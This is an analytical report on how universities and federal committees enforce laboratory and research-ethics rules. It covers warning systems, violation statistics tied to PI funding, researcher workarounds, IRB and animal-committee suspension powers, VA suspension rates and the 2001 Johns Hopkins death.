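One person can thus collect five first warnings from five people, as a participant at one meeting feared. Each of the five sees an isolated lapse, which is minor by definition. They have no way to combine their observations and see a repeated failure, which is at least moderately serious. When the university's associate lawyer asked how many people in the room spent most of their time on chronic problems, about half said they did.

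People from the laboratories wanted no record kept because they thought this would protect ongoing research from trouble over small lapses. But they wanted their own decisions recorded. When the lead attorney edited the framework, mostly correcting its grammar, committee members were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long while, and then asked for complete minutes and officially recorded votes.

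Safety practitioners and researchers who discussed the framework in 2021 also disliked the lack of a written record. In *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, published by the American Chemical Society's safety division (DCHAS), one worried that people could forget an undocumented warning or deny it had happened.

### Complaints that end among colleagues

John Butts, the coordinator who described the melted motor, gave the committee a half-joking account of how a complaint would be escalated. The safety representative talks to the person responsible and, if that fails, to the PI. If the PI says "don't bother me", the representative brings in the department's coordinator, and they try again together. If the PI still says "don't bother me", they go to the department head. The head gets the same answer and turns to the department's safety committee, which Butts called "all powerful".

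Huising and Silbey thought he was being ironic, because the committee consists of faculty who don't want to be bothered either. The committee also decides how serious an incident is, so a complaint can stop there without anyone overruling the decision. Several professors wanted the university-wide committee to deal only with extreme cases.

The department head may not help either. A commenter in the DCHAS discussion pointed out that heads are usually colleagues with no more authority than the PI. Another commenter's department head had laboratories across the hall, and had already seen the problems and chosen to ignore them.

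Eastern's head of radiation protection remembered three cases reaching the top in over 25 years. If the university had about 500 laboratories throughout that time, that is roughly one case for every 4,000 years of laboratory work. Butts's account suggests that the number is low partly because some complaints stopped when no one else was willing to hear them.

Other universities rely more on deadlines. *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014) describes how the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) rebuilt its inspection system after the fatal fire there. Inspectors return after 48 hours to check serious findings and after 30 days for the rest, then every 30 days until the laboratory has fixed everything. Unresolved problems go from the safety director to the department chair, the dean and the vice chancellor for research.

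Under UC Irvine's *EHS Inspections Escalation Process* (2024), software sends reminders when a deadline passes. The chair and assistant dean get a monthly list of findings 30 days overdue, and the vice chancellor for research and the provost get a quarterly list of open findings. If a PI disputes an order to stop dangerous work, the safety director makes the final decision.

Deadlines like these matter because a technician or coordinator no longer has to decide whether to complain about a famous professor. They don't solve the problem of the five oral warnings, since a deadline starts only once somebody has recorded a finding. Irvine's document is also a policy, so it doesn't show how often the provost acts on the list.

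### Rank, money and violations

If Eastern's scale doesn't reach some scientists, inspection records might show who they are. Basbug and colleagues analyzed records from 2006 to 2010 for 236 laboratories in nine departments of a research university in the eastern United States. They don't name the university, but it is probably Eastern, because it had the same kind of home-built management system and because Huising and Silbey mentioned in 2013 that Silbey was analyzing Eastern's records.

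Inspectors recorded 5,057 violations, an average of 6.6 per laboratory per year. Tenured PIs led 182 of the laboratories and untenured PIs led 54. Basbug and colleagues treated tenure as a measure of status and research funding as a measure of power, and predicted that both would be associated with more violations. Their analysis used the logarithm of funding, and the results are converted below to show the difference associated with a doubling of funding.

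| Comparison | Laboratories | Difference in violations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured and untenured PIs | 236 | 2.3 more for tenured |
| The same, allowing for department, laboratory size, publications and the PI's background | 170 | 2.9 more for tenured |
| The same, also allowing for funding | 153 | 0.8 fewer for tenured, not significant |
| Laboratories with twice the funding, allowing for tenure and the other factors | 153 | 0.5 more |
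| One laboratory when its own funding doubles | 181 | 0.6 more, marginally significant |

Tenured professors raise more money, which may be the only reason tenure predicted violations. But the study can't rule out a separate effect of tenure. With funding included, the margin of error for tenure runs from about six fewer violations a year to four more, a range that includes the earlier estimate of 2.9 more. That calculation also leaves out 83 of the 236 laboratories because of missing data.

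The link with funding is more consistent but modest. On these figures, a laboratory with ten times as much money as another would have about 1.5 more violations a year. A laboratory had 5.6 more violations in years when its funding was in the highest 5 percent than in years when its funding was below the median. Few laboratories can have moved that far in five years, so this estimate probably depends on a handful of cases.

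Comparing a laboratory with itself over time is the better test of whether money changes behavior, because it removes lasting differences between laboratories, such as the PI's personality and the type of science. The evidence from this comparison is weaker. If funding made no difference, a link at least this strong would still appear about 7 percent of the time. That is above the usual 5 percent cutoff, though Basbug and colleagues consider their hypothesis confirmed.

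### What a count of violations leaves out

Basbug and colleagues think that powerful scientists focus on their own goals and ignore people with less power. But money also pays for more equipment, chemicals and students, so an inspector has more to find. The comparison between laboratories adjusts for the number of people and publications. The comparison over time adjusts only for publications, so it can't distinguish a PI who has become more arrogant from one whose laboratory has become more crowded. Neither comparison measures how hazardous the work was.

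The study counts every violation equally, from an untidy bench to mishandled chemical waste, so a laboratory with ten missing labels would look worse than one where somebody handled a dangerous chemical without gloves. The yearly totals also don't show whether a PI fixed last year's problems, since a laboratory could correct them all and have new violations at the next inspection.

The claim that powerful PIs ignore feedback therefore rests largely on 105 interviews with coordinators and EHS staff. They described PIs who responded in three ways:

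- **Denying** that the rules mattered. One PI received the same findings for several years and later explained that he hadn't thought they were important.
- **Disputing** the findings. Another sent an inspector a long and rather vicious email insisting that his laboratory had no such problems.
- **Delegating** the repairs without supervising them. A professor with a prestigious chair left safety to a laboratory manager, who put safety training at the bottom of his list and told the coordinator, "It's not going to happen."

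Nobody interviewed the PIs, who might have described the same events differently. Basbug and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't say how common each response was. They estimate that the scientists who hold out until they face extraordinary consequences are a small part of the faculty.

### The letter that always worked

One professor's laboratory failed two or three inspections in a row. The university sent letters, and the third warned that it would close the laboratory to research if the next inspection found any problems. A postscript added that federal law would then require the university to report the stoppage to any federal agency funding the work.

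According to Basbug and colleagues, the third letter always got results, but their records search found that the university had never closed a laboratory over safety violations, although it had done so for financial misconduct and scientific fraud. This is good evidence for Ayres and Braithwaite's idea that a severe sanction can work without being used. It also suggests that sanctions can reach the scientists with the largest grants, since the letter threatened the funding that made them powerful.

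But a PI could ignore two letters before taking the third seriously, and a hazard may last for months in the meantime. The framework has intermediate steps, such as restricting purchases or suspending funds, but in this account the university went straight from asking for a cleanup to threatening closure. A participant in the DCHAS discussion complained of having nothing between an "innocuous notice" and a shutdown. Others pointed out that tenured professors keep their salaries during a closure while their students lose research time.

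The university might eventually have to carry out the threat to keep it credible. One commenter recalled a safety professional saying that closing one laboratory gets you an angry professor, while closing a second gets you a management system.

### Faults that scientists cannot fix

Scientists can fairly object to some of these figures. Huising and Silbey report that a significant share of the recurring faults at Eastern involved buildings and supplies, such as broken sashes on fume hoods and too few benches, which PIs often can't fix themselves. Basbug and colleagues counted work with a faulty fume hood as a violation, so a PI who kept using the hood while waiting for the repair could look like a repeat offender.

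Crowding might explain part of the link between money and violations. Grants at many universities grew faster than laboratory space, and PIs hired more people than they had benches for. The PIs chose to hire them, but the universities accepted the grants and assigned the space.

Some design faults had nothing to do with the PI. After the fatal fire, UCLA's inspectors found that eleven laboratories had cabinets for water-reactive chemicals directly under emergency showers. No one had noticed for more than a decade. Getting a fault repaired can also be exhausting. As a graduate student, one participant in the DCHAS discussion got no research done while trying to find out who was supposed to do a repair and who was supposed to pay for it.

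Universities assign the blame for such faults differently. Eastern's final framework lets the committee consider how far the person, rather than the institution, controlled the cause. At UCLA, a building fault stays on the laboratory's inspection record until the PI or the department corrects it. UC Irvine generally gives maintenance problems, including those with fire sprinklers, the lowest priority and allows 90 days to fix them.

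The scientists' reply doesn't excuse every violation, since a PI can insist on lab coats and get waste labelled without waiting for a repair crew. Separate figures for the violations a laboratory could have fixed and those it couldn't would show how much of the link with funding comes from scientists' behavior, but Basbug and colleagues did not publish them.

### Do the surrounding staff keep laboratories safe?

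Huising and Silbey conclude that holding faculty accountable may be an illusion, but they are more optimistic about safety. In their view, safer practice comes from surrounding unresponsive scientists with people who watch for problems, investigate them and fix them. They are more tentative in the article's abstract, asking whether this buffer might "paradoxically create an effective margin of safety".

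This is partly right, because students and technicians do most of the hands-on work, and a coordinator who reaches them may not need the PI. Staff can sometimes reach the PI too. One senior professor repeatedly failed to take the required online training. He was also the department head, so a complaint to the department head would have gone to him. The coordinator went to his office and sat beside him for two hours while he did the training. He argued with the material, learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways of handling biological waste. Basbug and colleagues note that coordinators could not do this if many scientists refused the training.

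Neither study gives accident figures that would show a margin of safety. Huising and Silbey relied mainly on notes from the committee's meetings. The official audit found full compliance, but the safety team had already picked "bad actors", the least cooperative scientists, for a practice audit, partly to make the official auditors less likely to sample them.

UCLA also had safety staff. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, quote the state's investigation of the fatal fire, which concluded that the safety office was well aware that researchers in virtually all laboratories routinely worked without lab coats. The office regarded this as "part of the culture". Staff who work around a laboratory can get used to its habits, especially if they have no way to change them.

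After the fire, UCLA's chancellor publicly backed the safety office, which began unannounced inspections in 2010. Lab coat violations fell from 7 per 100 research groups that year to 1 or fewer in each of the next two years. Gibson and colleagues, who were assessing their employer's program, credit training and the inspections for the drop, but acknowledge that they don't know whether accidents became rarer.

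Fear probably helped as well. Safety officers told Galasso and colleagues that many PIs were terrified after the fire, and some said "it could have been my lab". The prosecution of Patrick Harran showed that a PI could be charged personally, although he reached a settlement in 2014 and a judge dismissed the charges in 2018.

The scientists at Eastern had worried that closer enforcement would hinder research. Galasso and colleagues tested this with 592 chemistry laboratories across the University of California from 2004 to 2017. They compared laboratories that did experiments with those that did only theory or computation, which the new rules hardly affected. After 2008, the experimental laboratories' yearly output fell about 3 percent relative to the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

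## How rigid rule enforcement produces workarounds

Tighter enforcement had no measurable effect on how much the University of California's chemists published. But people who resent an inspector may stop telling the inspector things, which publication counts would not show. Bardach and Kagan made this argument about American industry in *Going by the Book* (1982), after interviewing officials and regulated businesses. They traced the resentment to regulatory unreasonableness, which means applying a rule where it costs a lot and reduces little harm.

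### From a misfit rule to more rules

Scholz also pointed out that a standard that suits the average firm won't suit every firm. Sites differ in their technology, the harm they could do and the cost of preventing it, but nobody knows enough to write a separate rule for each, and officials feel obliged to treat everyone alike.

Laboratories have the same problem. Evans and Silbey studied an American biomedical laboratory they call Med Laboratory. Scientists there were supposed to wear gloves when they carried cells, but university policy prohibited gloves in common spaces, including the elevator to one of their machines. Walter, the senior scientist who supervised safety, wondered whether to keep one glove on for the cells and take the other off to press the elevator button. Chemicals with toxic vapors belonged under an exhaust hood, but the laboratory's only chemical hood was full of hazardous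 waste because it was also the legally required waste storage area.

An inspector who can see that a rule doesn't fit may still apply it. Bardach and Kagan describe how, by 1982, changes in American law had pushed inspectors to be tougher. Inspectors also have reason to protect themselves, because overlooking a violation that later hurts somebody can end their careers, while writing up a harmless one annoys one manager.

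A strict inspector will nearly always find a violation. Rechtschaffen (1998), in *Deterrence vs. Cooperation and the Evolving Theory of Environmental Enforcement*, quotes a California prosecutors' guide conceding that no moderately complex facility handling hazardous materials can be expected to comply fully all the time. He also cites a survey in which nearly 70 percent of companies' chief lawyers thought full compliance with environmental law was unachievable.

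Rechtschaffen, a critic of the argument, describes its next steps. Managers who have tried to comply feel that the inspector gave them no credit. They volunteer less information, look for loopholes, contest findings and do the minimum. The agency then has to find violations without their help and collect evidence that will stand up in court, so it spends more and gets less compliance.

Loopholes lead to more rules. Rechtschaffen cites Robert Reich's argument that regulations became complicated because companies exploited every ambiguity in the simple ones, which forced agencies to spell everything out. More detailed rules are likely to misfit more sites, and the cycle repeats. Bardach and Kagan called this accumulation of rules a "regulatory ratchet", after the tool that turns in only one direction. An accident creates demand for a new rule, but hardly anyone campaigns to remove an old one.

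Their remedy was a form of cooperative enforcement, in which inspectors could overlook some violations.

### Does strictness really backfire?

Rechtschaffen objected mainly that hardly anyone had tested the argument. He also thought the kind of inspector being criticized was rare, since most agencies already leaned towards cooperation.

The evidence he collected is mixed. In North Carolina, a builder could save about $8,000 on a typical project by neglecting erosion controls, and researchers found that deterrence worked better than cooperation when the savings were substantial. New Jersey introduced mandatory minimum penalties for serious water pollution violations in 1990, and later reported that violations had fallen 78 percent since 1992. Rigid enforcement may have caused the drop, but known violations would also fall if companies became better at hiding them. California's workplace safety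 agency tried a cooperative program at some job sites in the early 1980s, and those sites had significantly fewer accidents than comparable ones. This result deserves somewhat more weight because accidents are harder to hide than most violations.

### Ethics committees and deceit

In research on people, the enforcer is usually an ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board. Many of these committees became more cautious after the US federal government suspended research at several institutions around 2000. *The IRB Paradox* (Keith-Spiegel and Koocher, 2005) argues that a committee's excessive zeal to protect participants may encourage researchers who feel unjustly treated to deceive it, and that it will rarely find out.

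In one published example, a researcher gathered most of her data through ordinary class assignments, then asked the committee for permission to use existing data. Another researcher submitted long, boring protocols that left out or distorted whatever the committee might dislike. Others started collecting data before they had approval, or never applied for it.

These stories show that some researchers evade review, but not how many do or whether strict committees cause more evasion than lenient ones. Koocher said in an interview, *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), that he and Keith-Spiegel had mailed more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires and received roughly 400 to 600 replies. Some respondents phoned to tell their stories, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to call. In another interview, *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), Keith-Spiegel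 said most of the cases she knew of came from social and behavioral research. She thought the more extreme ones were less likely in medicine, where the risks to participants and the chance of discovery may be greater.

Keith-Spiegel also ran an experiment in which researchers read about an investigator who committed some form of scientific misconduct after his committee turned him down. The descriptions varied in how fairly the committee had treated him. Readers disapproved of the misconduct, but they had much more sympathy for him if the committee had treated him badly. Sympathizing with someone who cheats is very different from cheating, but it might make colleagues less willing to report him.

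Bardach and Kagan blamed rules that didn't fit, whereas Keith-Spiegel puts more emphasis on how the committee behaves. One committee delivered bad news as a form letter with an X in a box marked "Disapproved". She therefore wants committees to explain a refusal and let the researcher reply, which they can do without approving anything they would otherwise reject.

Koocher once benefited from such a hearing. He wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents whether they ever worried about dying, and a physician on the committee objected that nobody could ask children such things. Koocher pointed out that researchers had already asked hundreds of children this question with no reported harm, and the committee let him go ahead.

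### Time spent on administration

Data on the time researchers spend on paperwork are far better than data on deceit. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American funding agencies and research institutions, surveyed researchers about paperwork in 2005, 2012 and 2018. The 2018 survey is the source of a widely quoted claim in the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) that the typical academic researcher spends more than 40 percent of federally funded research time on administrative and regulatory matters. More than 11,000 researchers took part, according to Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*. The IBM Center for The Business of Government gives the figure as 44 percent.

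Much of this time has nothing to do with safety or ethics rules. The 2012 survey put the total at 42 percent, and Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators’ time taken up by grant writing* reports that applying for grants was the largest item, at 15.4 percent. The other 27 percent or so includes managing the grants that researchers won. The figures are researchers' own estimates, and only 26 percent of those invited in 2012 responded, according to the FDP. People who are fed up with paperwork may have been more likely to respond.

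New or substantially changed requirements grew by 172 percent between 2013 and 2023, according to a presentation on the National Academies website. The 2025 report offers 53 options for simplifying them. Alan Leshner, who chaired the committee behind the report, suggests one cause in *Simplify Research Regulations*: each funding agency writes its own policies for complying with the same regulations.

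None of these figures measures workarounds. The amount of time a scientist loses to forms doesn't show whether that scientist follows the rules.

### Which rules scientists follow

Evans and Silbey have better evidence, because Evans watched what people did. She spent about two and a half days a week for 17 months at Med Laboratory, among 41 people researching blood diseases and cancer. She and Silbey identified 33 recurring safety practices. For each one, they recorded which of four things the scientists thought was at risk: their bodies, the environment, the experiment, or trust among colleagues.

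| What scientists did | Practices | Things at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a regulation or laboratory rule consistently | 15 | All four | Signing the log for radioactive materials |
| Adapted a regulation case by case | 6 | One to three | Wearing a lab coat |
| Used their own methods where regulations gave no detail | 9 | Two or three | Capping tubes quickly to limit toxic vapor |
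| Complied mainly for inspections | 3 | One | Keeping the space below the ceiling clear |

Regulations mostly protect people and the environment. The scientists most reliably followed those that also protected their experiments and their trust in one another. Several worried more about bacteria ruining weeks of work than about bacteria making them sick. This suggests that a safety office could improve compliance by showing scientists how a rule protects their experiments, when it does.

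The pattern may partly reflect how Evans and Silbey measured risk. They counted the risks that scientists acknowledged, and people who always follow a rule may be more likely to believe that it protects everything. They also studied only one laboratory. But the evidence of workarounds doesn't depend on how anyone classified the risks.

Before inspections, Walter walked around with a ruler marked at 18 inches, the clearance that fire regulations required between stored items and the ceiling. People removed whatever was too high, then gradually put it back afterwards. Pipetting by mouth was prohibited, but they didn't bother to hide the pipettes they used for it because they expected inspectors not to check.

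Scientists also often cleaned up spills without calling the safety staff. Bardach and Kagan predicted this loss of information, but it came less from resentment than from the consequences of calling. A visit usually stopped work for a while and showed everyone that the person responsible couldn't deal with the spill alone. A faster and more discreet cleanup might solve that problem, but a friendlier inspector would not.

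Some departures from the rules had a safety purpose. Experienced scientists put on lab coats only for work they considered particularly hazardous, so a coat warned others to keep their distance. The regulations required coats for most tasks, but if everyone had worn one all day, it would no longer have served as a warning. Sam, a postdoctoral researcher, complained about colleagues who wore the required layers for virus work and then carried tubes of virus across the laboratory to a shared centrifuge, where the tubes could spill.

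### When a fixed rule is better

Discretion has its own problems. An inspector may overlook a violation because the rule is silly, or because the offender is a friend, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Flexible enforcers are also easier to fool. In 1996 an audit of Virginia's environmental regulators, who favored cooperation, found that they had failed to take meaningful action against persistent and serious violators. Koocher saw a similar weakness in lax ethics committees, whose members felt they knew everyone at the institution and let some studies through without enough scrutiny.

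Experts' judgment is least reliable about rare accidents, because experience seldom corrects it. Two of the three rules that Med Laboratory followed mainly for inspections were fire rules, which required clear space below the ceiling so that sprinklers could reach the flames and clear corridors so that people could get out. Its senior scientists also joked that lab coats were for when you are cold, though the technician who died after the fire at UCLA was not wearing one.

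Fixed rules help newcomers most, since they can't yet tell a sensible shortcut from a lazy one. Alice, a new doctoral student, couldn't judge which precautions were excessive, so she generally wore her lab coat. She and two others called themselves the "lab coat gang" and put up with sarcastic remarks from colleagues. *Resisting or governing risk?* (Evans, 2014) describes junior members using formal rules to resist the authority of senior scientists. A student can point to a written rule when a more powerful colleague says the coat is unnecessary.

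Judgment also depends on knowledge that people forget or take with them when they leave. One technician's mentor had taught him to dissect mouse embryos in small droplets, which produced little waste. He forgot this, filled whole dishes instead, and threw the bloody liquid into a bin meant for sharp objects. During Evans's fieldwork, 15 of the group's 41 members left and others replaced them. Walter said he knew what was happening at his own bench but not three benches away. He decided people should stop bringing in a potentially lethal acid because the group had grown too large for everyone to know who was using what.

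A fixed rule is especially useful when colleagues can't see the hazard. Med Laboratory worked with a virus that could infect humans, with unknown effects. Anyone using it had to post a sign on the door and tell everyone in the room, and colleagues enforced the rule themselves. When a postdoctoral researcher named Praveet found a radioactive spill in his oven, he checked the log and saw that nobody had signed it since his own last entry, months earlier. Some people began wearing their radiation badges even for work that didn't involve radiation. Nobody knew whom to trust until the person responsible came forward.

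The glove problem needs a fixed rule too. Walter's idea of using a gloved hand for the cells and a bare hand for the button would work only if everyone did it, because the next person to press the button can't see what was on the last person's glove.

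## Committees that can suspend a single study

Eastern's safety coordinators could ask a scientist to stop work but couldn't order it. Inside research institutions, US federal rules give that power to institutional review boards, which oversee research on people, and to institutional animal care and use committees. If either suspends a study, the institution's president can't simply restart it. Institutional biosafety committees, which oversee work with genetically modified organisms and similar material, also approve research, but any power they have to suspend it comes from their institution.

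### What the rules allow

| | Review board | Animal committee | Biosafety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum membership** | Five, including a scientist, a nonscientist and an outsider | Three under the Animal Welfare Act, five under Public Health Service policy; both require a veterinarian and an outsider | Five, including two outsiders who represent the community |
| **Grounds for suspension** | Breach of the board's requirements, or unexpected serious harm to participants | Departure from the approved protocol; the Public Health Service adds breaches of its wider standards | None in the federal rules |
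| **Can officials overrule it?** | No | No | Covered research needs the committee's approval, but the rules don't cover suspensions |
| **Who outside must hear** | The responsible federal department or agency | The Department of Agriculture, the federal Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare or both, and federal funders | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), about significant violations and accidents |

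A review board can suspend a study because of harm alone, even if the investigator did nothing wrong. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 9-3* quotes the federal rule that allows this. For animal research, the Animal Welfare Act regulations mention only work that departs from what the committee approved, according to *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* in the eCFR, the government's online code. Southern Illinois University's *IACUC Policy 330* gives the Public Health Service's broader grounds.

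Suspending animal research takes a majority vote at a meeting with a quorum of more than half the members, so two votes can be enough on a committee of five. The rule for review boards sets no voting procedure for suspensions. Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *113.1 Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (2025), the boards suspend studies at a convened meeting, but a board's chair or the responsible official can also suspend a study.

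Senior officials can block research that a review board or animal committee has approved, but they can't approve research that it hasn't. They keep some influence because the chief executive appoints the animal committee's members. That committee can stop a study, but the regulations generally don't let it tell scientists how to design or carry one out.

NIH's current biosafety guidelines list the committee's functions, including approving research, reviewing it periodically and reporting violations. Suspension is not on the list, though an institution can delegate further functions to the committee. NIH wants to replace these guidelines with a policy that covers more biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) lists consistency with the other two kinds of committee as an aim, but the draft policy doesn't list a power to suspend. NIH took comments until October 19, 2026, and its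 June slides (NIH, 2026) scheduled the final policy for the fall.

### Milder measures

Most problems don't call for a suspension. Committees can first:

- require changes to the protocol
- set a date for correcting a fault
- ask for retraining
- monitor the study more closely, through visits, audits or earlier renewal
- agree on a temporary pause with the PI

Animal committees inspect facilities every six months and must set a plan and deadline for correcting each deficiency they find. If the institution misses the deadline and a significant deficiency remains, the committee has 15 business days to report it to the Department of Agriculture and any federal funder. The regulations also require a complete review of each study at least every three years, but a committee can supervise a study more closely by reviewing it more often.

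The biosafety procedure at Ohio State University comes closest to an enforcement pyramid. After an investigation, the PI receives a memo listing the necessary corrections. If the PI doesn't fully comply, the biosafety officer issues a stop-work order in cooperation with the committee chairs, and the university considers withdrawing research funds.

An agreed pause can keep a problem from leading to suspension. UAB's *Suspension or Termination of IRB-Approved Research and Administrative Hold* (2007) covers both suspension and the "administrative hold", a term many institutions use for a pause the investigator accepts voluntarily. Such a hold usually doesn't count as a suspension, which makes it easier for the investigator to accept and for colleagues to propose.

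### From complaint to reinstatement

Suppose a technician complains that a laboratory is giving rabbits less pain relief after surgery than its protocol requires. The steps in this example come from federal rules and several universities' procedures.

The animal committee has to review a complaint and, if warranted, investigate. Animals in pain can't wait for the next meeting, so some institutions let one person suspend the work sooner. UC Davis' *Protocol Suspension* (2019) gives the attending veterinarian this power. Otherwise the committee meets, finds that the laboratory has departed from its protocol, and votes to suspend.

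The rabbits still need food, housing and treatment. The University of Maryland's procedure (2024) requires the PI to arrange alternative funding, for example from the department or college. A suspension can therefore cost a laboratory money as well as delay its work, even if nobody intends it as a punishment.

The responsible official must then report the suspension outside the institution. The University of Montana's *Reporting Suspensions and Noncompliance* requires immediate contact with the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, followed within three months by a written report with an explanation, the corrections made and any minority views on the committee. Maryland also reports to funders that require it and to AAALAC International, a private accreditation body. The Department of Agriculture must also be notified, because the Animal Welfare Act covers rabbits.

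While the study is suspended, the official works with the committee to correct the cause. The PI might retrain the staff and start a log of every dose. At Maryland, the committee then decides whether to reinstate the study, and an official can't reinstate it alone.

Stopping a study on people requires more care, because a participant may be doing well on an experimental drug or may need monitoring after the last dose. Florida State University's *Suspension or Termination* lets the board require or permit safety follow-up, insist on continued reports of adverse events, and have current and former participants notified. When the investigator asks to resume, UTHealth's *Suspensions and Terminations* (2008) lets the board agree, agree with restrictions or continue the suspension.

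### How often committees suspend studies

National figures are hard to find, even though committees must report suspensions to federal agencies. The best available data come from the 107 research facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). *Using Quality Indicators to Assess and Improve Human Research Protection Programs* (Tsan, Nguyen and Brooks, 2015) counts studies that these facilities suspended or terminated for cause.

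| Year | Studies audited | Suspended or terminated | Over concerns about participants | Over concerns about the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (includes animal and safety research) | 2,978 | 83 (2.8%) | 25 | 40 |
| 2011 | 3,558 | 47 (1.3%) | 16 | 31 |
| 2012 | 4,249 | 63 (1.5%) | 31 | 32 |

Each audit covered up to three years, so the figures for 2011 and 2012 suggest about one suspension or termination for every 200 years of research on people, or a higher rate if many studies were short. At Eastern, about one case reached the top for every 4,000 years of laboratory work. The comparison is rough because one rate counts studies and the other counts laboratories, but committees seem to use their power far more readily than universities use theirs.

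One reason may be that a board can suspend a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. More than two-fifths of the cases in 2011 and 2012 arose from concerns about participants. Unlike an enforcer moving up the pyramid, a board may stop a cooperative investigator's study because the risk has changed.

Late reviews interrupted more studies than suspensions did. In 2012, approval lapsed for 209 human studies because the board's regular review was overdue, more than three times the number suspended or terminated for cause. A lapse also requires the investigator to stop, and only 4 of the 209 studies continued. Animal researchers complied much less often. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, found that 47 percent of VA investigators kept working during a lapse in 2012, though only 7 percent did so in 2015. Animal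 experiments may be harder to pause, and a lapse probably feels less serious than a suspension.

The 2015 article counts the fall in suspensions since 2010 as an improvement. It considers whether boards had become less willing to suspend studies in order to make their programs look better, but judges this unlikely because some other indicators hadn't improved and site visits had confirmed some of the gains. Those reasons support the data in general, but suspensions could still have fallen either because investigators behaved better or because boards overlooked problems. *Assessing the Quality of VA Animal Care and Use Programs* assumes that the number of suspensions reflects how adequate a committee's oversight is, but a high number could indicate an alert committee or badly run research. If headquarters rewards low numbers, it gives committees a reason not to suspend studies.

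### What mandatory reporting does to a vote

Every suspension must be reported to federal funders, which is what the university threatened to do in its third warning letter. When colleagues vote to suspend a study, the people who control grants therefore find out, and the institution can't quietly forget the suspension.

Colleagues have reason to hesitate before making a report, because it may embarrass someone they work with and attract inspectors to the institution. At worst, it may contribute to an agency's decision to suspend all of the institution's research, including their own.

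Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would have created less of this reluctance to suspend, because a compliance group could keep the matter inside the company if management did what it asked. An animal committee has to report a suspension even when the institution accepts it. No one knows how many votes this requirement changes, because a count of suspensions can't include the ones that committees avoided.

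The rules limit what a committee gains by avoiding a vote to suspend. Montana's procedure also requires the committee to contact the federal office immediately about serious or continuing violations, even if it suspends nothing. To avoid reporting a case, members would have to decide that the violation wasn't serious. But that is a matter of judgment, and a committee that dislikes reporting has a motive to judge leniently.

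Under NIH's draft biosafety policy, incidents trigger reports, so stopping the work would not require an extra one. Institutions would have to tell NIH within 24 hours about possible laboratory-acquired infections, any incident in a laboratory at the two highest containment levels, and compliance violations at any level. They would also have to post all incident reports online, including minor ones they wouldn't have to send to NIH. The public can currently get incident reports through freedom of information requests, according to a comparison published by NIH (2026).

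This could shift the reluctance from the committee to the laboratory staff, who have to report the incident first. Scientists at Med Laboratory already cleaned up spills without calling the safety staff, and a public report would give them another reason not to call. As a partial remedy, the draft proposes a national center to collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment.

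### Too lenient or too cautious?

Committee members have a reason to go easy on colleagues who may review the members' own studies next year. In *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, Tsan and Puglisi (2023) blame the deaths of two volunteers in early-stage trials, Jesse Gelsinger at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999 and Ellen Roche at Johns Hopkins in 2001, on egregious violations by the investigators, the review boards and the institutions.

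They also describe the opposite complaint, that boards delay or prevent important research, raise its cost and hold back careers without any demonstrated benefit to participants. They concede there is little or no evidence that review protects people. A randomized trial could provide that evidence, but federal rules prohibit running most studies without review.

Tsan and Puglisi instead tracked harm at the VA. Serious, unexpected harm related to research fell from 1.19 events per 100 audited studies in 2010 to 0.37 in 2021. They conclude that the VA's protections appear to be effective. But the rate was still above 1 in 2015 and 2018, and they had no unreviewed studies for comparison. The boards also decided which events were unexpected and related to the research, so a lenient board could lower the reported rate.

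The suspension figures don't settle the dispute either. In 2011 the VA recorded 43 of these events and 16 suspensions or terminations over concerns about participants. In 2012 it recorded 17 events and 31 suspensions or terminations. Boards may have been too slow in 2011 and too quick in 2012, or the extra suspensions may have prevented harm. The totals don't show which studies had the events.

Both complaints could be right about different stages of a study. A committee can refuse a proposal with little trouble. The animal regulations require it to give reasons and let the PI respond, but not to tell an outside agency. Suspending a study that is under way interrupts people's work and leads to a report. A committee that wants to avoid trouble would therefore be strict about approving studies and reluctant to suspend them. The researchers who told Keith-Spiegel and Koocher about deceiving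 their boards were mostly trying to get approval, which fits this explanation. Testing it would require figures on refusals and suspensions from the same committees.

Adding outsiders is one way to reduce leniency, since they don't need the other members' votes for their own research. But they usually know less about the science, and an animal committee needs only one outsider, so the others can easily outvote that person. Under the regulations, though, any member can demand that the full committee review a proposed study, and the committee must include minority views in its six-monthly evaluations of the institution's animal program, which federal inspectors can read.

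## When the government suspends a whole institution's research

A review board can suspend a study that has gone wrong. If the board itself is partly at fault, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can stop all the research on people that it funds at the institution, including the work of scientists who followed every rule. It did this at Johns Hopkins in 2001 and at the New York State Psychiatric Institute in 2023. The FDA took a narrower step against a gene therapy institute at the University of Pennsylvania in 2000.

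### One approval behind every grant

Before an institution can use HHS money for research on people, it must give a written assurance that it will follow the federal rules. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which approves these assurances for HHS, says each one commits the entire institution, including its officials, review boards and investigators. If OHRP suspends the assurance, every study that depends on it has to stop, so HHS doesn't have to act against each study separately. OHRP can also restrict an assurance by attaching conditions to it.

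### A death at Johns Hopkins

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for a Hopkins study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. In May 2001 she inhaled hexamethonium, a chemical doctors had once used to treat high blood pressure. She developed a cough and was in intensive care five days after inhaling the chemical, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002). She died on June 2.

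In a letter to Hopkins on July 19, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) blamed both the investigators and the review board at Hopkins's Bayview Medical Center, which had approved the study:

- Neither had found the published evidence that hexamethonium could damage the lungs, though a routine database search would have turned it up.
- The supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only, and the board didn't know this.
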